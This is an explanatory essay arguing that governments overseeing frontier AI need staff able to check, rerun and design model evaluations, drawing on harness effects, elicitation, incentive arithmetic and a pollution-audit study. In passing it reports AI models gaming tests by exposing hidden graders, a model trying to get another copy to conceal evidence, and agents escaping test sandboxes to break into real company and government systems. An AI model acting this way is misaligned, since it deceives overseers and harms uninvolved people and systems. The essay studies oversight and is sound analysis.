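# The case that AI regulators must be able to evaluate frontier models themselves

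## What does it mean for a regulator to evaluate an AI model itself?

Governments that oversee the most capable AI models need to know what those models can do, how they tend to behave and how well their safeguards hold. Most of that knowledge comes from the companies that build the models, which test them and publish the results. Some people who study AI oversight argue that this arrangement fails, and that government staff must be able to run tests, probe safeguards and check developers' claims themselves. Critics answer that private testers could do the work, or that governments would do it badly. The two sides sometimes argue about different things, because "evaluate" covers several activities and "itself" can mean anything from having experts read a report to running a laboratory.

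A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The same model drafts letters, writes software and answers questions about chemistry, so nobody can list its uses in advance. The frontier also keeps moving, and lawmakers who need a fixed threshold tend to base it on the number of computing operations used in training. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" at a tenth of that number. These counts help a government identify which models to examine, but it takes evaluations to measure what those models can do.

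An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards work. A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help or exceeding its permissions, such as training it to refuse to explain how to grow a pathogen.

### From question to verdict

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model would help an unskilled person break into a company's computer network. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, explains how its testers approach questions of this sort. (The account predates February 2025, when the institute still had "Safety" in its name.)

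Testers first define the risk by writing out a path to harm that specifies who the attacker is, what the attacker cannot do alone, and which of the missing steps a model might supply. A careless choice of risk undermines the rest of the evaluation. For example, the institute found that a model's performance can differ greatly between branches of hacking, so a poor score in one branch does not rule out danger in the others.

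Testers then build a task that stands in for a real attack, because it would be irresponsible to let a model attack a real company. In one common format, the "capture the flag" challenge, testers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in their own computer system, and the model has to find it. The task is useful only if success on it correlates with success in a real attack, and experts in the field have to confirm that it does. If the test concerns an unskilled attacker, testers should also phrase their prompts as a beginner would, and the institute suggests taking them from recorded conversations between beginners and AI systems.

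A model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software around it that turns text into action. It passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results, keeps a memory of earlier steps, and supplies tools and instructions. Testers also have to keep the model inside the test environment, which is difficult. Schwab and colleagues cite the institute's own count, from July 2026, of nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which agents (models that carry out long series of actions) took unauthorized actions affecting real systems and people.

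When testers first run the model, it usually fails, either because it lacks the ability or because they have not found the way to bring it out. Working out which is called elicitation. Testers reword the prompts, change settings such as the randomness of the output, give the model extra training on similar problems, break its safeguards, or improve the harness. The AI Security Institute admits it has "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a motivated attacker might. Testers can also overestimate a model's ability if they tune it on the same tasks that they later score, so they keep one set of tasks for tuning and another for scoring.

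A test that asks a model to find a hidden flag is easy to score, because the model either finds it or doesn't. For open-ended questions, human experts write a marking scheme, a second AI model applies it, and testers compare its marks with those of people. When the test is of an agent, someone also has to read the log of the steps it took. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press for *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that a flight-booking test can look like a success if one checks only the booking, even when the agent made a huge mistake along the way.

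The last step is to judge what the results mean. In an invented example, the testers decide beforehand that finding 20 of 40 flags would be cause for concern. A professional finds 30. The model finds 12 in a plain harness and 23 after a week of elicitation, so the verdict depends on whether the testers did that extra work. The test is also only a stand-in for real break-ins, and the testers have to rely on the path to harm they wrote out at the start to infer real-world risk from the score. The institute considers the science too immature for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe.

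The time available also limits what a regulator can conclude. The AI Security Institute describes three tiers of testing as its ideal. The first consists of automated tests and takes one to two weeks, including checking and writing up the results. If a result is worrying, testers spend another week or two on manual elicitation and new attacks on the safeguards. The most thorough tier takes several weeks and adds full red-teaming, in which experts try to make the model or its safeguards fail, and sometimes trials that compare people working with and without the model. A tester who gets the model ten days before release does not have time for the third tier, even if the first produces worrying results.

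### Steps, access and three strengths of the claim

Researchers who compared auditing in nine industries divide an audit into three steps: developing the test, collecting evidence with it, and judging that evidence. In the hacking example, development covers choosing the risk, the task and the harness; collection covers elicitation and scoring; and judgement covers comparing the result with the threshold and deciding what the comparison means. Different organisations can carry out each step. An evaluation is in-house when government employees design, run or judge it, rather than simply buying it as a finished product.

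What testers can do also depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, they send inputs and read outputs, as a customer does. White-box access lets them examine the model's internal workings, including the numerical weights set by training. Grey-box access lies between the two, and might let testers train the model further or see the probability it gave each word, without handing over the weights. The version testers get and when they get it matter too. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the US government's testing centre has often received models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and has tested some of them before release. If a test of the public version finds no dangerous ability, the model may lack that ability or its safeguards may be hiding it. Testers who have both versions can find out which.

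With these pieces in place, the claim that government "must be able to evaluate" models comes in three strengths.

On the weakest reading, government staff must be able to read a developer's test report and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. They would ask how long the developer spent on elicitation, what the test harness allowed the model to do, and whether anyone read the logs. This requires a few skilled people and a developer willing to hand over its records, but no access to the model. This version is hard to reject, since a government that cannot check reports has to take them all on trust.

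On a stronger reading, government staff must be able to rerun existing tests themselves, which requires access to the model, computing power and engineers. The US institute did something close to this when it evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release; it published the results in November 2024. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) reports that the institute's testers used publicly available methods to get past the model's safeguards and obtain answers it should have withheld. Rerunning tests catches mistakes and false reports, but not problems that the tests themselves miss.

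The strongest reading is that government must be able to design its own tests. Its staff decide which risks matter and build new tests for them. That takes researchers, experts in fields such as biology and computer security, and often secret information about how real attackers work. This level is the most expensive, but it is the only one at which government does not rely on others to work out what to test for.

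One can accept the weakest claim and reject the others. Much of the dispute is about whether that position is stable, since people who never run or build tests may lose the ability to check them.

### Testers and regulators

A regulator can give binding orders and punish those who ignore them, while a testing body gathers information. One institution can do both jobs but doesn't have to. Of the three best-known public bodies in this field, only the European one is a regulator.

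The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was set up in November 2023 as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It says it has over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It tests models before and after release, by agreement with the companies. It has no regulatory powers, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the politics of its American counterpart, credits it with real influence in government. Its findings inform regulators' work, it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

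The American body has had three names. The Commerce Department announced it on 1 November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials described the change as a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. A presidential order of September 2026 then told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", as TechRadar reported in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, and NIST's page now lists the centre as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to that page, its job is to sign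 voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cyber, biological and chemical weapons. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to Edwards. AISI has over three times its staff, Transformer reported in July 2026, and the Associated Press put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. No statute sets out the centre's duties, but a House committee unanimously approved a bill in June 2026 to write it into law, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

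The European Commission created its AI Office in early 2024, inside its directorate-general for digital policy. The office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under the Act, the Commission may evaluate such a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and since August 2026 it can also fine the developer. The Commission says the office has more than 125 staff, but their work ranges from research funding to uses of AI in health, and only one unit deals with the safety of the most capable models. So the office has the strongest legal position of the three bodies but, as far as its published structure shows, a smaller team of testers than AISI.

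The European arrangement is unusual. Schwab and colleagues mapped AI rules in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that governments had given almost no evaluation body the power to act on its findings. Outside the EU, none of the twenty requires model developers to carry out evaluations. "Regulator" is therefore a loose term in this argument. It often means a public testing body that passes its results to others who have the power to act and may or may not heed them. In the US, Transformer points out, neither the rest of the federal government nor the companies have any legal duty to heed the results.

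Some supporters of government testing want to keep it separate from enforcement. One body would learn to test models, and the agencies that already regulate medicine or finance would use what it learns. MeriTalk reported that Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind the bill on the American centre, told a hearing that the centre's evaluations are essential to "a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators". Brookings also wanted Congress to make the institute permanent, with well-paid and nonpartisan technical staff, but was content for companies to come to it voluntarily. The case for government testing does not by itself settle whether the testers should have enforcement powers.

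### Where the argument comes from

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) is an early and full statement of the case. Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Jack Clark of the AI developer Anthropic proposed that governments continuously measure the capabilities and effects of AI systems, instead of calling in experts whenever something went wrong, and build the core of this capacity in-house.

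They gave three reasons for the in-house work. First, if civil servants set the objectives and work close to the people who measure, the results are more likely to fit the decisions policymakers face. Second, the work would train public employees to analyse advanced technology, and they could then advise other departments and deal with companies and universities with more technical knowledge. Third, a government that owns its datasets and tools can use them for new purposes and depends less on third parties.

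Whittlestone and Clark also predicted what would happen if governments did not build this capacity. Companies would exploit the lack of measurement to deploy technology that harms people outside the transaction, and governments would have no tools to respond. The gap in knowledge between the state and the private sector would widen until a deployment surprised policymakers, who would then legislate in a hurry and without understanding. Others, most likely private companies, would step in in the government's place, paying for measurement schemes that served narrow commercial interests.

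These predictions are hard to score because they were conditional on governments not building evaluation capacity, and from late 2023 some governments built some of it. The prediction about surprise has still held up well. Transformer describes a chaotic American response to Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026, in which officials first imposed export controls and then senior officials pressed for access to be reopened. But the United States had a testing centre by then, and the centre appears to have tested the model days before it went offline. The episode may support the view that governments need to be able to evaluate models, but it also suggests that this ability helps little without influence.

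Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 proposal was mainly about systems already on the market. Their leading example was facial recognition, where NIST had tested more than a hundred products in 2019 and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. A customer can run such a test, and the proposal explicitly limited governments to analysing what was commercially available, without seeking "privileged access to internal IP". Testers now ask for much more, including unreleased models and versions without safeguards. They argue that a frontier model may be dangerous from the day of release, and that its public version may hide the ability they are testing for. That is a sensible argument, but it changes the proposal, because a government can test as a customer without anyone's consent but needs either a law or the developer's goodwill to test an unreleased model.

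The other difference is who does the testing. Whittlestone and Clark expected a hybrid, in which government sets the direction and owns the core infrastructure while outside researchers do much of the work. They thought governments would mostly not assess particular systems under the EU's new rules. In their view, governments should concentrate more on designing assessments than on repeating them, and decide what an assessment must contain so that industry could not "mark their own work".

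### The argument in premises

Put together from its various supporters, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A developer's own test results can mislead a government, even when the developer reports them honestly.
2. Commercial incentives push developers towards testing too little and reporting too favourably.
3. A fixed set of tests soon stops being informative, so a government cannot acquire one and go on using it.
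4. Some of the knowledge that one needs to judge an evaluation comes only from running evaluations.
5. That knowledge goes out of date quickly, so staff have to keep practising.
6. Government testers can do some things that nobody else can, especially where secret information is involved.
7. The public will not, and should not, trust oversight unless a body that answers to it has done some of the testing.
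8. Independent private evaluators cannot fill the same role.
9. Governments can test well enough for the benefits to outweigh the costs and the failures.

Conclusion: a government that oversees frontier models must have staff who can check, repeat and, at least for the gravest risks, design evaluations.

If developers' results mislead and their incentives make matters worse, someone other than the developer should test the models, but a private firm could do it. The case for testing by the state depends on the premises about secret information, public trust and the claim that private evaluators fall short. The practice of other safety regulators is evidence on the last two, since those regulators have already had to choose between testing products themselves and relying on others.

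Some premises support only the weaker or the stronger versions of the conclusion. The fact that tests soon stop being useful is a reason for government to design new ones, or at least to have a steady supply. The premise that some knowledge comes only from practice matters most, because it links the cheap, modest demand that government be able to check to the more expensive demands. If that premise is false, a government could hire a few well-read sceptics, give them the right to see developers' records, and let others run the tests.

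## Why might a developer's own test results mislead?

When an AI company releases a frontier model, it usually publishes a system card, or model card, which describes the tests its staff ran and the scores the model got. Even if everything in the card is true, a government that relies on it can get the wrong idea of the model, because each score depends on choices the testers made, and a reader who sees only the score can't correct for them.

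### Harness and effort

ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of machine reasoning, built ARC-AGI-3 out of small puzzle games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the goal and rules by trial and error. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the foundation published two scores for it on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9% (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Both scores came from the same model playing the same games, but with a different harness, the software that connects the model to the games.

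The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to condense a long history instead of cutting it off.

OpenAI had learned in July how much this can matter. Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8%, which puzzled the company because the same model had completed a full Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the Standard harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. With two settings that OpenAI uses in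 its own products, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI ran that comparison itself, but the foundation's later result for Astra is consistent with it.

Both of Astra's scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the tools its maker designed for it. A government worried about dangerous abilities probably has more use for the Provider Adapter score, since people outside the company can use those tools too. A government relying on the Standard score would have underestimated Astra, while the Provider Adapter, the developer's preferred setting, came closer to showing what the model can do.

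Comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% caused confusion because the figures came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the comparison spread widely, including through TNW's own launch coverage. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase. OpenAI's launch announcement gave the 99.9% as a headline result. A company has commercial reasons to prefer the higher number, but it could also sincerely believe that the higher number is the fair one. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all included results on ARC Prize's tests in their model cards in 2025. A reader who wants to compare those results needs to know how each company ran the test.

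The foundation's results for Astra also show how much elicitation effort can change a score. Users can set how much reasoning the model does before it acts. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at the "low" setting and 62.7% at "max". It scored 35.2% at "none", twice its score at "low", so testers can't assume that more reasoning always helps. On the Provider Adapter, the setting hardly mattered, and every score fell between 96.7% and 99.9%. A team that kept the Standard harness and only increased the model's reasoning would have stopped at 62.7%, and might have mistaken that for the model's limit.

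Testers face the same problem with dangerous abilities as with puzzle games. The UK's AI Security Institute has warned that its quickest automated tests give low confidence that a score represents the most a model can do. Like ARC Prize, it must also choose between tailoring its methods to each model and keeping the results easier to compare.

### How to count cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon" on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model would succeed half the time. METR estimates it by giving the model tasks that take those people from minutes to about a day.

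Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that exposed the hidden tests METR would use to mark it. On another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR then had to decide what to do with those attempts.

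| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours, Sol would be roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, Sol would be far ahead of both.

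Each treatment has arguments for and against it. Counting cheating as failure is METR's normal rule, but a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for software it never wrote, although its ability to find and exploit a hidden flaw may matter a good deal to someone worried about hacking. Discarding the attempts seems neutral, but it left METR with no data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so any estimate far above that length is mostly extrapolation.

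METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR's independent test gave no clear answer, so it relied partly on the developer's own results.

This measurement problem would have been the same in a government laboratory. METR handled it by publishing all three figures. Had it followed its usual rule and published only the first, it would not have misreported anything, but readers would not have known how uncertain the number was. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often a model cheats, so a developer that used different wording might not have faced the choice.

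### Versions, graders and omissions

A card also has to specify which version of the model the testers used, because "without safeguards" can mean several things. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of Sol and one that METR describes as "railfree". In the cyber evaluations that Anthropic reviewed in July 2026, the models ran without the monitoring and classifiers (separate programs that detect misuse) that protect the public product, but they kept their safety training. Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training and might complete a task that the other versions decline.

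Developers can also fairly object that the public learns little about a product from tests of a version without its protections. When tests by outside evaluators went wrong in the summer of 2026, OpenAI stressed that its models had run in configurations that "did not reflect ordinary deployment". The evaluators had removed the protections on purpose to measure the models' underlying ability, and a score obtained that way can't show how well the protections work.

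The choice of grader also matters when answers are open-ended. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI graders judged the quality of the sources a model cited in a news-reporting test. Graders calibrated against expert opinion agreed with the experts much better than ordinary frontier models did, and rewording the ordinary models' instructions did not close the gap. The researchers build such graders for a living, so they have an interest in the result. Still, a developer that uses an ordinary model as its grader could publish inaccurate scores in good faith.

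Developers also leave some evidence out of what they publish. Anthropic gave METR (2026) non-public evidence for its review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. Companies have decent reasons to withhold some material, including trade secrets and details that could help an attacker, but the public then has to judge the conclusion on less evidence than the reviewer had. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on Sol before publication. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of the post's conclusions, and that it understood the purpose was to protect confidential information. It also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

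Officials who ask for the underlying records may not get them. After OpenAI replied to questions about its models' security incidents, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) wrote back to complain that the company had not released the logs the congressman had requested.

### What a clean report is worth

If a government sees only the verdict of a developer's test, the quality of that test matters a great deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of new models have some dangerous ability and that the test wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The developer truthfully reports that its model tested as "not dangerous". How worried should the government still be?

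Take 1,000 such models, of which 200 are dangerous and 800 harmless. The test clears 760 of the harmless ones. If it catches 90% of the dangerous models, it misses 20, so 20 of the 780 models with a clean report are dangerous, or 2.6%. If it catches only 40%, it misses 120, and the share rises to 120 out of 880, or 13.6%. In general, with *p* for the prior chance of danger, *s* for the share of dangerous models the test catches and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the chance that a model with a clean report is dangerous is

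*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

The second figure is more than five times the first, although the developer was honest and wrote the same report in both cases. A regulator that can't run its own tests or otherwise judge the quality of the developer's test doesn't know which figure applies. If it considers the two equally likely, it should put the probability of danger at about 8.4%. That is lower than the 20% it started with, but it may still be too high for the regulator to permit a release that it would permit at 2.6%.

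If the developer instead reports "dangerous", the chance that the model is dangerous is 82% with the good test and 67% with the poor one. So a government can act on a developer's warning without knowing much about the test behind it, but the value of a reassurance depends heavily on how thoroughly the developer tested.

Real testers can't calculate *s*, because nobody has a few hundred models whose danger is already known to try a test on. They can get some idea of it by running the test on a model whose abilities they already know, or by spending another two weeks on elicitation to see whether the score rises. A developer could do this and publish the results. A government could also do it if it had access to the model and people with the right skills.

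### What developers found late

So far the developer has known what happened in its own tests. In 2026 that turned out to be optimistic.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected the incident to its own testing. Jake Taylor helped set up the American government's testing centre and now runs an AI company.

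The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of these runs a model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation, with the earliest cases in April. The tests were capture-the-flag challenges, and the prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. This was false because Anthropic and the partner that supplied the test environment had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

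In the most serious of the three incidents, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the time it published its account hadn't noticed anything.

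Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. The evidence had been in its logs for up to three months, and the company concedes that reading them more thoroughly, or monitoring the tests as they ran, could have revealed the problem. The Office of Rep. Casar argues in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

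Government testing probably would not have helped much with the misconfiguration. An official who read the logs of 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six, and one who repeated the tests in a properly sealed environment would have seen no break-in. The power to make the company search its own logs would have been more useful.

Anthropic's later admission is better evidence for outside tests. In a September follow-up, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present" (misalignment means that a model acts against what people intend). The company had looked for problems, but its tests missed this one, as with the 40% test in the example. It has since added tests aimed at this behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured challenge that the model can't solve within its permitted scope.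 A second team with different ideas might have thought of such a challenge earlier.

The Australian case was mainly about late disclosure. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, OpenAI apologises for what its models did to Australian government websites in June during internal training and evaluation. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of the detail. OpenAI had asked an experimental model to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model got into non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service, ran commands there, and retrieved internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records.

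Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a more exact timeline, based on documents the government later tabled in parliament. The breach took place on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a retrospective review prompted by the Hugging Face incident. The company told the government four weeks later, on 10 September, in an email to an address for security tips from the public. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. Officials were also slow, taking nine days to pass the news from the tips inbox to his office and to Australia's AI Safety Institute.

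OpenAI's first account also differed from its later one. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but in its statement of 28 September it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between, or used "credentials" in two senses. Either way, a government that relied on the email would have been misinformed for over two weeks.

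Testing before release would not have caught this case, because OpenAI intended the model only for internal use. System cards describe products, so they don't cover the internal models involved in some of the riskiest activity of 2026.

Outsiders discovered, or at least publicised, other incidents. In *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites*, Nolan (2026) reports that independent researchers identified more sites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had taken unauthorised actions. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which a swarm of its agents targeted a wiki, only after Reuters reported it.

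### What better reporting could fix

Developers can fairly answer much of this by pointing to the bad results they disclose themselves. Most of what anyone knows about the Anthropic break-ins comes from Anthropic, which published an unflattering account within a week of finding them. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents in which Sol had misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR found this reassuring, reasoning that a company that catches and reports such incidents would probably catch worse ones. By the arithmetic above, a government can also believe bad news of this kind more safely than the rest of a developer's report.

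METR's reassurance is limited, however, because a future model that misbehaves much less may have improved or may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks nobody can tell which from ordinary pre-release tests, because doing so takes deep access to the developer's internal systems. That favours the developer's own staff, or outsiders it lets in, over a government laboratory that gets a finished model.

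Developers also know their models best. OpenAI worked out why Sol did so badly at puzzle games, whereas a government team with a generic harness could easily have recorded 7.8% without investigating why it was so low. Goldfarb and colleagues think companies can't credibly grade their own work, but they call many companies' self-evaluations sophisticated and transparent. They add that regulators rarely have the expertise to design such tests themselves.

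Better reporting standards would solve much of the problem and cost far less than a state laboratory. A standard could require developers to name the harness and model version, state how long they spent on elicitation, and give results under each reasonable treatment of cheating. ARC Prize has already decided to publish both of its harness scores, clearly labelled. Taylor, who also wants public tests, suggests that government agencies should buy AI systems only with evidence of what the developer checked, by what method and with what uncertainty. A law could also set a deadline for reporting incidents and name an office to contact. OpenAI seems open to something like this. Satter reported for Reuters that, after the wiki story, the company said its disclosure practices "need to expand" and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment.

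Standards of this kind would deal with most of the harness, version and cheating problems, since the developer knows what it did and only has to write it down. They would probably have shortened the delay in Australia. They would do less to show how good the test was. With full disclosure, a government would learn that the developer had spent two weeks on elicitation, but the developer, a private evaluator or the state would still have to use access to the model to find out whether a third week changes the score.

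## What do commercial incentives do to self-testing?

A developer that has spent two weeks on elicitation has to decide whether to spend a third. If the extra week turns up nothing, the company has lost a week, and if it turns up a dangerous ability, the company may have to delay the release, build new safeguards or publish a result that worries its customers. Neither outcome brings in money soon, so a company that cared only about the next quarter would stop at two weeks, and it could do so without lying to anyone.

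Most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company that built it. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, point out that developers of advanced AI may cause severe and unpredictable harm to people who never agreed to bear it, which is the standard economic argument for government intervention. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a release has a 1% chance of causing damage of 10,000, and that the company is worth 500. The expected damage is 100, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most 5. Any profit above that makes the release worthwhile for the company.

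Developers also control much of what outsiders see. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any outside assessment that uses non-public information, and public documents rarely show whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess models, so have a stake in this, but their description fits the earlier case of METR, which needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

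The result a company wants depends on the test. It wants its model to score high on writing software and low on helping hackers, though the two tests measure overlapping skills.

### When does a false report pay?

Economists have a simple way to think about this. Suppose a company has found a fault in its model and is considering whether to report that there is none. The false report is worth *G* to the company, perhaps because it can start selling earlier. The regulator re-tests the model with probability *q*. If it does, it finds the fault with probability *d* and imposes a penalty *F*. The expected penalty is the product of the three, so a company that looks only at the money reports truthfully only if

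*q* × *d* × *F* ≥ *G*.

If *G* = 50, *F* = 200 and *d* = 0.8, a re-test carries an expected penalty of 160, so *q* must be at least 50/160, or about 0.31. The regulator can skip more than two-thirds of reports, as long as companies can't predict which ones. The table shows how the share it must re-test changes with its skill and the size of the penalty.

| Chance that a re-test finds the fault (*d*) | Share to re-test if *F* = 200 | Share to re-test if *F* = 1,000 |
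|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 31% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 20% |
| 0.1 | no share is enough | 50% |
| 0 | no share is enough | no share is enough |

A heavier penalty can make up for mediocre testing but not for a complete inability to test, because if *d* is zero, the expected penalty is zero however large the fine. The regulator's level of skill, *d*, must be at least *G*/*F*. Below that, the regulator can re-test every model and still not deter a false report.

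Penalties are also capped. California's Senate Bill 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act caps fines on developers of general-purpose models at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Three percent of annual turnover is about eleven days' revenue, so if *q* × *d* is 0.25, the expected fine is less than three days' revenue. A few weeks' lead over a rival could well be worth more than that. The European Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model, which would hurt far more, but it would need solid evidence. If re-tests sometimes find faults that aren't there, higher penalties also do more harm to honest companies.

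An AI regulator would use spot checks slightly differently from a tax office. There are only a few frontier developers, so the regulator could probably examine all of their main releases and save effort by re-testing only some of the results. A system card may report dozens of results, and staff could choose a third of them at random after the company had published the card.

The model assumes that the company knows about the fault, but a company that stopped testing after two weeks may not have found it. A regulator can cover this case by imposing the penalty whenever a re-test finds a serious fault that the company didn't report, whether or not the company knew about it. The inequality then applies to careless testing too, with *G* including the money saved on tests the company didn't run. The drawback is that some companies will be penalized for honest mistakes.

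The inequality does not depend on whether the re-tester is a civil servant or a contractor, but the regulator would need a way to tell whether a contractor's *d* was 0.8 or 0.1.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Factories in western India have provided unusually good evidence on these incentives. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution control board. The rules were strict on paper. The board could strike off an auditor for false reports, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest one at a typical textile plant cost roughly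 40,000. At that price, many auditors could not have been taking all the readings they reported.

The economists worked with the board on an experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. They randomly chose about half the plants for a new system, which ran for two years. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, so the plant neither chose nor paid its auditor. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

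Under the old system, auditors often reported that plants met pollution limits when they did not. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, including 73% in a narrow band just below it. When the colleges measured the same plants, 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed compliance.

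The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from more honest firms joining the scheme.

The plants responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, although the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because of how the board enforced the limit. When its inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the electricity less than 10% of the time, compared with over 70% of the time for plants at more than ten times the limit. Better audits made detection more likely for every plant, but *F* was large only for the worst polluters.

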